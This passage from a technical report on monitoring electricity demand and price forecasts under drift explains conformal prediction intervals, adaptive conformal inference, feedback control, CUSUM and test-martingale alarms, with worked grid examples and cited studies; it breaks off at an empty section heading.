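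Training on the same data produces such shared errors. Suppose two demand models with different designs were both trained on data from before a boom in rooftop solar. For a clear noon, one predicts 10.0 GW and the other 10.1 GW, but new panels have reduced demand to 8.7 GW. The forecasts differ by only 0.1 GW, yet both are at least 1.3 GW too high. The three networks of Delle Femine and colleagues, also trained on the same data, all failed on the unseen grids, although the published errors don't show whether they erred in the same direction.

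A useful second model therefore needs different data or a different method, so an ensemble of networks trained on the same data isn't enough. DC power flow isn't fitted to past cases, so it can't inherit a surrogate's training errors. For demand, a forecaster could estimate rooftop solar output from current records of installed panels and subtract it from a separate estimate of household consumption. That would expose the shared solar error, but the two forecasts could still agree and both be wrong if they relied on the same incorrect temperature.

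## Conformal prediction intervals when the data keep changing

A forecaster can attach a range to tomorrow's demand forecast, even though no equation can show in advance that the forecast is wrong. A 90% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome nine times out of ten, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Conformal prediction builds these intervals from a model's past errors. It works with any model, including a vendor's forecast that the utility can't inspect, and its basic form has a mathematical guarantee of coverage. That guarantee no longer holds when the data drift. Researchers have found several ways to restore coverage, but these create a new problem for monitoring, because an interval that adapts can keep its coverage while the forecasts get worse.

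### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast 99 days kept out of training, and record the absolute residual for each day, which is the size of the error regardless of its sign.
3. Sort the 99 absolute residuals from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Call it h.
4. For a new day with forecast f(x), give the interval from f(x) − h to f(x) + h.

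If the 90th smallest residual is 640 MW and the forecast is 10,000 MW, the interval runs from 9,360 to 10,640 MW. In general, with n residuals ranked from smallest to largest and a target miss rate of α, the half-width h is the residual in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than nine residuals, a 90% interval has to be infinitely wide because that position is beyond the largest residual.

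The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. If the new day is exchangeable with the 99 held-out days, its residual is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 residuals. It is no larger than h exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The argument doesn't require normally distributed residuals or even an accurate model, since a poor model has large residuals and therefore gets wide intervals. The same ranks also lead to conformal p-values and test martingales, which accumulate evidence of drift.

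The 90% is an average over both the possible sets of held-out days and the conditions in which forecasts are made. One set of 99 held-out days may happen to contain small residuals and another large ones, so the coverage that a particular h achieves varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More held-out days reduce this variation, but they don't even out coverage across conditions. For example, overall coverage is exactly 90% if the intervals contain 97.5% of outcomes in four-fifths of all hours but only 60% in the remaining fifth, the sunny middays.

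A refinement called conformalised quantile regression allows intervals to be wide on days that are hard to predict and narrow on easy ones. The model predicts a lower and an upper bound, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the conformal step moves each bound by an amount calculated from past errors. The coverage guarantee still holds only on average across hard and easy days.

### How drift breaks the guarantee

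After a drift, the new residual is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In the invented April example from the start of the report, noon demand varied around the prediction with a standard deviation of 400 MW. If those errors follow a bell curve and there are many held-out days, h is about 658 MW. Now let the model forecast b megawatts too high on average. Coverage becomes

Φ((658 − b) / 400) − Φ((−658 − b) / 400),

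where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value.

| Average over-forecast (MW) | Coverage of the "90%" interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 200 | 86% |
| 400 | 74% |
| 800 | 36% |
| 1,200 | 9% |

The last row corresponds to the rooftop panels in that example. The interval is as narrow as before but now misses more than nine outcomes in ten.

Electricity data also break exchangeability without any drift, because one hot day tends to follow another, but this reduces coverage much less than drift does. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the loss of coverage and finds it small when the data's behaviour is stable and the influence of the past fades quickly. The paper also reports simulations with 300 points for fitting a model, 300 for calibration residuals and 300 for testing, repeated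 50 times. Split conformal prediction had close to 90% coverage on three kinds of stable series. In a fourth, the average level jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test point, and coverage fell to about 84%. That is higher than the 74% the table suggests for a jump of that size, probably because the simulated model's inputs were recent values, which soon reflected part of the jump.

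### Weighting past errors

One repair is to give more weight to the past errors that best represent current conditions. Under covariate shift, the right weight for a past day with input x is

w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was in the held-out data).

The half-width h is then the smallest value for which the residuals no larger than h carry at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new day, whose residual the calculation treats as infinite.

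For example, suppose 10% of held-out afternoons were hot and next summer 30% will be. Each hot afternoon gets a weight of 3 and each mild one a weight of 0.78. If errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW on mild afternoons and 600 MW on hot ones, the unweighted 90% interval has a half-width of about 543 MW, which would cover only 84% of next summer's outcomes. Weighting raises the half-width to about 662 MW and restores 90% coverage.

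Weighting assumes that the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed, that the held-out data contain every kind of day to come, and that someone knows the new proportion of each kind. Sun and Yu (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* that forecasters typically don't know how their data will shift. Weighting can't correct for a concept shift, because the weights, like novelty scores, depend only on inputs.

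Weighting residuals by age doesn't require describing the shift. A common choice multiplies a residual's weight by a constant such as 0.99 for each step into the past. With hourly data, a residual then loses half its weight in under three days and more than four-fifths within a week. This assumes that the next error will resemble recent ones. If it doesn't, coverage falls short by an amount that depends on how much weight remains on unrepresentative residuals, according to a bound described by Wang and Girolimetto (2026) in *conformalForecast*. Faster decay keeps that amount small after a change but leaves few residuals for estimating h. Age is also a crude guide to relevance. Stocker and colleagues note that a heatwave may resemble one from two years ago more than the weather of two days ago, and describe methods that weight residuals by similarity instead.

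### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, reacts to misses without modelling their cause. It keeps a working error rate, αₜ, and uses it in place of the target α when choosing h. After each outcome it applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval. An outcome inside the interval raises it by 0.1 points. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

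Adding up the updates over T steps gives

(misses / T) − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / (γT).

The right-hand side can't grow without limit. If the working error rate falls below zero, the interval becomes unlimited, so the next outcome can't be a miss and the rate rises again. If it exceeds one, the interval is empty and the next outcome must be a miss, which lowers the rate. The rate thus stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which leads to the bound that Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, restate from the original work:

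| (misses / T) − α | ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. It is useful over a year but nearly useless over a week. The table shows the largest possible gap between the actual miss rate and the 10% target when the working error rate also starts at 10%.

| γ | One year (8,760 hours) | One week (168 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 points | No limit |
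| 0.01 | 1.0 points | 54 points |
| 0.05 | 0.2 points | 11 points |

A larger γ gives a tighter bound but less stable intervals. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower the working error rate from 10% to below zero, so the forecaster has to issue an interval that includes every possible value.

ACI also needs each outcome before it sets the next interval, but a day-ahead forecaster issues intervals covering many hours before learning any of the outcomes. Wang and Girolimetto note that no one has established a long-run guarantee for the version of ACI they use for multi-step forecasts with late feedback. For a ranking of transformers by failure risk, feedback could take years.

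In the simulated jump, ACI covered about 90% at all three step sizes that Stocker and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.01. So did exponential and linear weighting by age, and a method that keeps replacing old residuals with new ones. Using only the last 50 residuals from before the jump gave 81%, worse than no repair. Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the described set-up, in which ACI and the weighted methods use only residuals from before the jump. Reweighting those residuals can't adjust the interval for a jump that none of them contains. At a step size of 0.001, ACI could lower its working error rate by only about 2 points in 300 steps, which should leave coverage near 85%. The 90% coverage would make sense in both cases if the software also added new residuals during the test. The simulation is good evidence that an unadjusted interval fails, but weaker evidence about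 which repair is best.

### Misses that cluster

A 10% miss rate over a year of hourly forecasts means 876 misses, and the ACI guarantee doesn't require them to be spread out. All 876 could fall around midday, with two misses on 60% of days and three on the rest. With γ = 0.01, the working error rate would rise by 0.4 points on each day with two misses and fall by 0.6 points on each day with three. These changes cancel, so over the year neither overall coverage nor the working error rate would show a problem.

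A utility could run ACI separately for each hour of the day, but each version would get only 365 updates a year. With γ = 0.01, the yearly bound for noon is 25 points. Raising γ to 0.05 lowers the bound to 5 points but makes the intervals swing more from day to day.

Sanchela and Anand apply the sum of the updates to any shorter window of w steps and show that its miss rate equals the target minus Δ/(γw), where Δ is the change in the working error rate over the window. If the working error rate falls by 3.6 percentage points in 24 hours with γ = 0.01, there were six misses that day instead of the expected 2.4. The working error rate is therefore a running count of misses, which can show that too many have occurred recently but can't predict the next one.

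Sanchela and Anand tested how well prediction intervals maintain their coverage within a day, using nine wind, solar and hydropower datasets. In one wind example, a neural network without ACI covered 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 steps but only 54.7% in some selected 24-hour windows. Because those windows were selected, they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. In a broader test of all 24-step windows, ACI reached its 90% target in about 61% of them on average.

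Chance alone would produce a similarly low figure. A window meets the target only if it has at most two misses in 24, and if misses were independent with a 10% probability each, only 56% of windows would qualify. The average shortfall below 90% is more informative because it also measures how far windows fall short. It was about 4 percentage points for ACI, compared with 2.5 for independent misses. ACI's misses clustered, but only moderately on average.

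ACI does worse just after a sudden change. In a simulation with γ = 0.001, Sanchela and Anand more than doubled the standard deviation of the noise, and ACI covered only 70 to 72% of the next 180 outcomes. Their variant, which reacts more strongly to misses that come in clusters, covered 86%. On the nine real datasets, the variant met the target in 72% of windows, but its intervals were 4 to 57% wider than ACI's and covered about 93% of outcomes overall. If misses were independent, a method with that coverage would meet the target in roughly three-quarters of windows. Running ACI with a lower target miss rate might have achieved much of the same gain.

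### Price spikes in Britain

Clustering matters most when the misses fall in the costliest hours. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) forecast British day-ahead electricity prices for every hour of 2025. Their neural network's 90% intervals covered 89.5% of all prices. Correcting each bound daily, using errors from the latest 60 days with available prices, raised coverage to 90.0% and increased the average width from £32.5 to £34.1 per megawatt-hour.

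The original intervals covered the price in six of the 52 hours when it exceeded £200, and the corrected ones covered it in ten, or 19%. The researchers had pooled the errors from all hours of the day, so every hour on a given day got the same correction. Such a correction can fix the average width, but it can't widen the intervals specifically for the hours when a spike is likely.

A quantile regression forest, which builds its intervals from prices in similar past hours, did have information about the spikes and covered 71% of them. Combining the forest with the neural network and a standard statistical model covered 65%, with almost the same average interval width as the original network. Testing only on hours when prices spiked can favor a model that exaggerates, as in the tests of record-breaking weather, and even perfect 90% intervals would miss some of the highest prices. But the combination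 also did better over all hours, with an interval score of 44.1 compared with 51.7 for the corrected network. The score adds a penalty for misses to the interval width, so lower is better.

The daily correction was more useful for the network's 80% intervals, which had covered only 77.8% of outcomes. It raised coverage to 80.1%, while a fixed correction based on the second half of 2024 raised it too far, to 84.8%. Recent errors were a better guide than older ones, which is the assumption behind weighting errors by age.

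### Feedback control

ACI adjusts an error rate and then looks up the corresponding residual. Conformal PID control, which takes its name from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in engineering, adjusts the half-width directly. Its first part is

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + η(missₜ − α),

where η is now an amount in the units of the forecast. With η = 50 MW and a 10% target, a miss widens the interval by 45 MW on each side and a hit narrows it by 5 MW. The integral part adds a further correction if misses have exceeded the target over a long period. An optional third part forecasts the next error, which helps if errors are regularly larger on, say, Fridays. The long-run guarantee assumes that errors have some upper limit and that the integral part becomes strong enough when misses accumulate. Unlike ACI's, it extends to forecasts several steps ahead, although a longer delay weakens it over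 any fixed period.

In *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles*, Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024) applied the first two parts to day-ahead electricity prices in Germany and six Italian zones. They retrained four neural networks every day and corrected the upper and lower bounds separately for each hour of the day, starting from six months of past errors. This avoids the pooling that limited the British correction. The German test ran from June 2019 to the end of 2020, so it included the pandemic lockdowns. Agrawal and O'Sullivan report that the method restored coverage from about 74% to 80%. Brusaferri and colleagues describe the gain as better coverage in each hour, which is closer to what an operator needs than a better overall average.

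Wang and Girolimetto compared five methods of adding prediction intervals to the price forecasts that AEMO, the Australian market operator, publishes every five minutes. They combined these into 15-minute forecasts up to an hour ahead and evaluated 90% intervals for New South Wales from April 5 to 29, 2026. The methods had similar coverage over all four horizons, from 88.9% to 90.5%, but each method's coverage over the latest 100 intervals, about a day's worth, fluctuated appreciably.

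The interval widths differed more than the coverage. PID control with a simple error forecast gave the narrowest intervals at 15 minutes, averaging A$26 per megawatt-hour compared with A$38 for split conformal prediction on a rolling set of recent errors. But at one hour, PID control gave the widest intervals, averaging A$81 compared with A$68. Over all horizons, the rolling split method had the best interval score of the five methods. A utility that can promptly update its set of recent errors may gain little from a more elaborate controller.

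### Change-point methods

A change point is a moment when the data start to behave differently. Some change points are predictable, such as the shift from night to day, but ACI and PID control react only after misses have occurred. Sun and Yu's method uses a second model to estimate which state the system is in, and keeps separate residuals and a separate working error rate for each state. When the state is uncertain, it merges the intervals of the most probable states.

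On hourly electricity demand with a 90% target, a version of split conformal prediction that keeps adding new residuals covered 85.7%, ACI covered 89.8% and the change-point method covered 91.2%. ACI and the change-point method were both close to the target, so the case for the change-point method depends on when each method's intervals missed the actual demand. In the example Sun and Yu plot, ACI's intervals were wider than necessary at night and too narrow when the state changed, while the change-point method's were more even. The change-point method's intervals were about three times as wide as ACI's on average, but widths varied so much between series that this comparison is unreliable.

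The state estimates don't have to be very accurate. When Sun and Yu corrupted half the state labels in simulated data, coverage stayed at 90% or above and the intervals widened by 4 to 11%. But each state must recur often enough for the method to collect residuals from it. Clear and overcast middays would qualify on a grid with a lot of rooftop solar, but the first weeks of a new free-electricity tariff would not, because there are no earlier residuals from that state. If panels keep spreading, the residuals stored for clear middays also become outdated.

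### Stable coverage can hide a worse model

All the adaptive methods keep coverage near its target by changing the interval. A dashboard that shows only coverage can therefore look normal while the model deteriorates, and it becomes less informative as the adaptive method improves.

Results from Sanchela and Anand show that an operator who sees only the coverage of ACI's intervals can miss how little they narrow the range of possible outcomes. For wind power in the area of the German grid operator 50Hertz, a neural network's unadjusted intervals covered 75% of outcomes. ACI raised that to 90% by making them 56% wider on average. At an Indian solar plant, coverage rose from 59% to 88%, but the intervals became more than six times as wide.

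How the intervals adapt determines which other measure reveals the deterioration. The table again assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 400 MW. It shows the value each measure settles at after the method has adapted, so coverage is 90% in every row.

| What changed | How the intervals adapt | Interval width | Working error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any method | 1,316 MW | 10% |
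| Errors became 25% larger | ACI with old residuals | 1,645 MW | 4% |
| Errors became 25% larger | ACI with recent residuals | 1,645 MW | 10% |
| Forecasts became 1,200 MW too high | Recent residuals, same distance above and below | 3,425 MW | 10% |
| Forecasts became 1,200 MW too high | Recent residuals, separate upper and lower bounds | 1,316 MW | 10% |

When the model's errors grow, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) calibrated on old residuals has to lower its working error rate to widen its intervals, so a persistently low rate is a warning. If ACI is calibrated on recent residuals instead, the larger errors enter the calibration set and the working error rate returns to 10%, so only the interval width still shows the change.

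In the last row even the width is back to normal. The upper and lower bounds, which are set separately, have both moved down, so the interval now runs from 1,858 to 542 MW below the forecast. An interval that excludes its own forecast is a clear sign of bias, but a monitor has to check for it. Where the method uses the same distance above and below the forecast, nearly all the misses fall below the interval, which reveals the bias.

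The table omits ACI with old residuals after a 1,200 MW bias because ACI could then reach 90% coverage only by issuing unlimited intervals in more than four hours out of five. The largest of 99 old residuals would typically be around 1,100 MW, too small to cover most of the new errors. A monitor should count unlimited intervals separately, since they always contain the outcome and would make average width meaningless.

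None of these studies set an alarm on interval width, so they don't show how early such an alarm would come or how often it would be false. Intervals also widen for harmless reasons, such as a stormy month. It is fairer to compare their width with that of the same season a year earlier, or with the width of intervals that the same conformal method produces around a simple baseline forecast. If only the model's intervals widen, the model itself is the more likely cause.

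None of these measures would reveal the 876 midday misses. To find them, a monitor has to calculate coverage separately by hour, season and weather. It should form the groups from information available before the outcome, such as forecast cloud cover. Agrawal and O'Sullivan found that in the British market in 2023 and 2024, 40% of prices exceeded £150 when forecast demand minus wind and solar output was at least 30 GW. An operator could have checked coverage in those hours without waiting for a spike.

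Small groups produce false warnings. In a 30-day month, an accurate 90% interval for noon should miss three times on average, but if misses are independent, there is a 7% chance of six or more. If a monitor checked all 24 hours separately, one or two would look that bad in an average month by chance. Grouping hours that share a likely cause of misses, such as 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. on clear spring days, gives more outcomes per group. However, misses on the same day often have the same cause, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses.

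## Raising an alarm as evidence of drift accumulates

One month with six missed noons instead of three may be bad luck, but several in a row probably aren't. A monitor needs a rule for combining these weak signs and deciding when they indicate a change. The simplest rules compare a batch of recent data with older data. Sequential rules update a running total after every outcome, and some limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

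### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures how unlikely the difference between two datasets would be if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) describes three such tests that suit a model's inputs.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one variable at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between the share of old readings at or below some value v and the share of new ones:

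Z = max over v of | F_old(v) − F_new(v) |.

Engineers monitoring many variables can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 50 variables and an overall rate of 5%, each variable's test has a permitted rate of 0.1%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables together. It uses a similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, like the one in a Gaussian process:

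MMD² = (average similarity among old inputs) + (average among new inputs) − 2 × (average between old and new).

If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero. Engineers shuffle the old and new inputs together many times and recalculate the result each time to find out how large a value chance alone could produce.

In the third test, engineers train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then try it on inputs it wasn't trained on. If the old and new inputs are alike, the classifier labels about half of these correctly. With 200 test inputs, an accuracy above 57% is unlikely to be luck. The inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new show what has changed, and an engineer can check the forecasting model's errors on those first.

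All three tests react to the seasons. Suppose winter temperatures average 0°C and summer ones 25°C, both with a standard deviation of 5°C. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between them is then 0.99 out of a possible 1, even though only the season has changed. Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, applied a change-point algorithm to three years of hourly data from a California office building, and it flagged seasonal changes in electricity use as drift. Retraining a neural network only on data from after the last change point cut its average error by 44%. A grid model retrained this way could enter the next winter with no cold weather in its training data.

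Comparing January with earlier Januaries avoids most of the seasonal variation, but temperatures in neighbouring hours are too similar to count as separate evidence. If this January is 2°C warmer than the last and the standard deviation is 4°C, the largest gap between the two months' cumulative temperature distributions is about 0.20. With 744 independent hourly readings in each month, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when that gap exceeds 0.07. If each day contributes only one independent reading, the threshold should be 0.35, and the warmer January would not raise an alarm.

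Like novelty scores, these tests react to harmless changes and can't detect a concept shift caused by something nobody records. Residuals can reveal such a shift once outcomes are known.

### CUSUM

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up residuals that are larger than usual. First, standardise each day's residual by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its normal standard deviation. Call the result z. Then update

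Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

starting from zero, and raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k, often 0.5, pulls the sum back towards zero on ordinary days. A second sum with −z in place of z catches residuals that are drifting downwards, as they would with new rooftop solar.

Suppose the average residual grows by 0.01 standard deviations a day, or 4 MW if the standard deviation is 400 MW. Ignoring noise, the sum stays at zero for the first 50 days because the average residual doesn't exceed k. It then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on each day, so after m more days it is 0.005 × m(m + 1). It crosses a threshold of 5 after 32 more days, so the alarm comes on day 82, when the forecast is off by 328 MW on average. Noise usually brings the alarm forward, because a run of high residuals can raise the sum early, while low ones can't push it below zero.

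The table compares thresholds for k = 0.5. The alarm times do not account for noise. The last column uses a standard approximation for a single sum and assumes independent, normally distributed residuals.

| Threshold h | Alarm after a jump of one standard deviation | Alarm under the slow drift | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 days | Day 78 | 11 months |
| 5 | 10 days | Day 82 | 2.6 years |
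| 8 | 16 days | Day 90 | 52 years |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays the slow-drift alarm by only eight days and makes false alarms about twenty times rarer. With the threshold at 5, lowering k to 0.25 would bring the alarm forward to day 57, but false alarms would come every 142 days on average. Real forecast errors tend to persist for days, for example during a heatwave, so false alarms will be more common than calculated here.

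### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. A monitor that runs an independent test at the 5% level every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within a month. At the 1% level, the chance is still 97% within a year. It grows more slowly when the tests use overlapping windows, because they share data, but it still grows.

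*Who Drifted* (2026) tested drift alarms in a different setting, where a language model grades another system's answers and either may change. A rolling test of the average raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. After calibration, Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised them on only 8% and 3%, but it detected a subtle change in only 8% and 40% of the streams that had one.

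CUSUM controls the average time to a false alarm, so it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that this average can be long even when false alarms often come early, provided the remaining runs last long enough. Where a false alarm would be very disruptive, for example because it takes a model out of service, an operator may prefer to limit the chance of ever having one.

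### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A test martingale provides such a limit. It starts from conformal p-values, which rank each new residual among past ones. With n past residuals from days kept out of training,

p = (number larger than the new one + u × number equal to it) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and the new residual counts as equal to itself. If two of 99 past residuals are larger than today's, p is between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the days are exchangeable and each new residual joins the reference set, every p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the earlier ones. When errors grow, small p-values become more common.

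Now imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of capital and bets that p-values will be small. A simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p each time. A p-value of 0.02 raises it by 48%, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The capital after t steps,

Mₜ = (1.5 − p₁) × (1.5 − p₂) × … × (1.5 − pₜ),

is a test martingale, and large values are evidence of change.

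If the gambler stops on reaching 100, the probability of ever getting there is at most 1%, because a fair game can't raise expected capital above the starting amount of 1. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often someone checks the total. If drift makes the capital grow by 5% a step, it reaches 100 in 95 steps, because 1.05⁹⁵ is about 103.

A fixed bet does badly if the change comes late. Before the change, the capital above typically shrinks by about 4.4% a step. Its average across runs stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs balance many losing ones. After 100 steps without a change, it is typically down to about 0.01, and if it then grows by 5% a step, it takes 188 steps to reach 100. Practical methods therefore hold back part of the capital or change the bet as evidence arrives.

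The 1% limit also depends on exchangeability, which forecast errors easily violate. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts covering 96 steps, with a new forecast at every step, in *The Premise Is the Problem*. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors are nearly the same. In simulations with no change, a test that should have raised a false alarm in at most three of 60 runs did so in 58 or 59. When the forecasts shared no outcomes, it did so in two or three.

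On real streams of electricity, weather and traffic data, keeping only one score in every 96 cut the share of sequences that triggered an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%. A utility that issues a seven-day forecast every day would also get correlated scores, because consecutive forecasts share six days. It could avoid this overlap by scoring only the day-ahead part of each forecast, but persistent weather would still make one day's error correlated with the next.

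### How WATCH separates mild shifts from harmful ones

An ordinary test martingale reacts to any change in the errors, including a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two martingales. The main one bets on p-values from the model's residuals. The second scores each input by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and because it uses only the inputs, it can detect only covariate shift.

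When the input martingale passes a preset level, WATCH starts adapting. It trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses the result to weight past residuals, as in weighted conformal prediction. In the earlier example, hot afternoons, which have larger errors, go from 10% to 30% of the total. Weighting the residuals raises the p-value of a 600 MW error from about 0.07 to about 0.13, so the error counts as less unusual. If the weights are right and the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed, the p-values are again spread evenly and the main martingale tends not to grow.

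| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift that weighting can handle |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

If a heatwave arrived after many homes had bought batteries, both martingales would probably rise, and the grid operator might blame the heat alone.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues trained a neural network on US medical-spending data and fed it 3,000 new cases, which shifted towards younger, better-educated patients after the first 500. The network's 90% intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes, so no alarm was needed. The standard martingale, averaged over 200 repetitions, passed its alarm level anyway, while the weighted one stayed below it and the intervals became narrower. Data on bicycle hire and superconductors gave similar results.

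They also tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs. With mild corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale (12.2 against 34.3 on average), but it missed slightly more real shifts (6.6 against 5.9). With the most severe corruption, WATCH detected the shift after 130 images on average, compared with 170 for the standard martingale.

How well WATCH adapts depends on its classifier. In a simulated example, logistic regression couldn't separate the old and new inputs, and WATCH raised an alarm over a shift that a small neural network handled easily. The false-alarm guarantee also weakens once adaptation begins, because every new p-value uses the same fixed set of past residuals and the p-values are no longer strictly independent. The limit on false alarms then holds only if that set is large enough to represent the true distribution of errors.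 The researchers also simulated the shifts in randomly sampled data, which removed the seasonal patterns and persistent errors that a grid monitor would face.

### Tests that track the model's loss

An operator may care less about whether the errors have changed than whether they have become too large. In 2021, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a test for this. The user chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each day when the peak forecast misses by more than 3% and 0 for other days. The alarm comes when

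(lower bound on average loss since deployment) > (upper bound on the original loss) + tolerance.

The lower bound accounts for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The tolerance lets the test ignore small changes, so it matches the definition of a domain of competence more closely.

However, the average since deployment responds slowly. Suppose large misses originally happen on 5% of days, and a rise of up to 5 percentage points is tolerated. If the rate stays at 5% for two years and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another year to pass 10%, and allowing for statistical uncertainty makes the delay longer. Restarting the average every quarter would help, but each restart uses up part of the permitted chance of a false alarm.

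Prinster and colleagues compared this approach with WATCH on simulated concept shifts. The table shows the average number of cases between the shift and the alarm. The first pair of methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The second pair were set for an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm. In that pair, WATCH used the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which sums the martingale's growth from each possible starting point.

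| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Loss test, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 average | Loss test, 20,000 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict limit, but most of that advantage disappeared under the looser criterion. The loss tests also used less information, because they recorded only whether each outcome fell inside its interval, not the size of the error. Their tolerance was zero, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method ignores changes too small to matter.

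Loss tests need true outcomes, which can be scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to predict the missing outcomes, then uses a small set of true outcomes to correct the average loss for that model's errors. The false-alarm limit holds even if the predictions are poor. But the true outcomes have to come from a representative sample, and a utility that inspected only its oldest transformers wouldn't have one.

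### Changes that come late

A standard test martingale adds each new residual to the reference set. After a change, larger residuals enter the set and make later ones look ordinary, so the evidence of drift weakens. Keeping the reference set fixed prevents this, but if the set happens to be unrepresentative, ordinary residuals can look like drift. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this false signal by calculating the exact distribution that the next residual's rank would have, given the earlier ranks, if nothing had changed.

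*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) instead deducts an amount from every bet to cover the uncertainty in the reference set. This deduction keeps the monitor from detecting small shifts. With 365 reference days and 95% confidence, the capital wouldn't grow if the average residual had a lasting shift of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

An earlier version of this approach was slow to detect late changes. Its median delay in detecting a jump of one standard deviation was 24 steps when the jump came at the start, but 216 when it came after 4,000 quiet steps. Liu and colleagues divide the starting capital among many bettors, with a new one starting at each step, so some capital is always untouched by earlier losses. After 4,000 quiet steps, their method caught 90% of the jumps within 72 steps, compared with 245 for the earlier version. They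 also prove that any monitor that limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm must become somewhat slower to detect later changes.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas likewise restart the betting at every step. They show that this speeds up both alarms that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm and alarms that have a long average time before a false one. In one simulation, their method detected the changes that occurred latest about 350 times as fast as a standard martingale with a fixed bet.

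### Why steady drift is harder than a jump

A slow change takes longer to confirm than a sudden one, even for a gambler who knows exactly what kind of change to expect. For normally distributed residuals, a shift of d standard deviations adds at most d²/2 a day, on average, to the logarithm of the gambler's capital. An alarm at 100 requires that logarithm to reach 4.6. This takes ten days after a sudden shift of one standard deviation, but 65 days under a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a day, and the first 30 of those days supply only a tenth of the evidence.

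One large jump in power markets came on October 1, 2021, when Australia's electricity market switched to settling trades every five minutes. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) found that a fixed 90% prediction interval based on earlier errors covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. If the misses were independent and evenly spread, an ideal bettor against the 90% claim would have multiplied its starting stake by 100 in about ten days. Utilities knew the date in advance, so they could have scheduled a check instead of waiting for an alarm.

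A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can also miss slow drift. If it measures each residual against the average of the previous 30 days, the slow drift always looks like a shift of 0.155 standard deviations, because the average rises with it. That is below the CUSUM allowance of 0.5, so the drift may continue for years without a sustained rise in the sum. Measured against a fixed reference, the shift would reach 0.82 standard deviations by day 82.

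The theory is weaker here too, because Liu and colleagues prove their guarantees on detection speed only for a change to a single new distribution, although they also simulated gradual drift.

### Keeping a frozen copy

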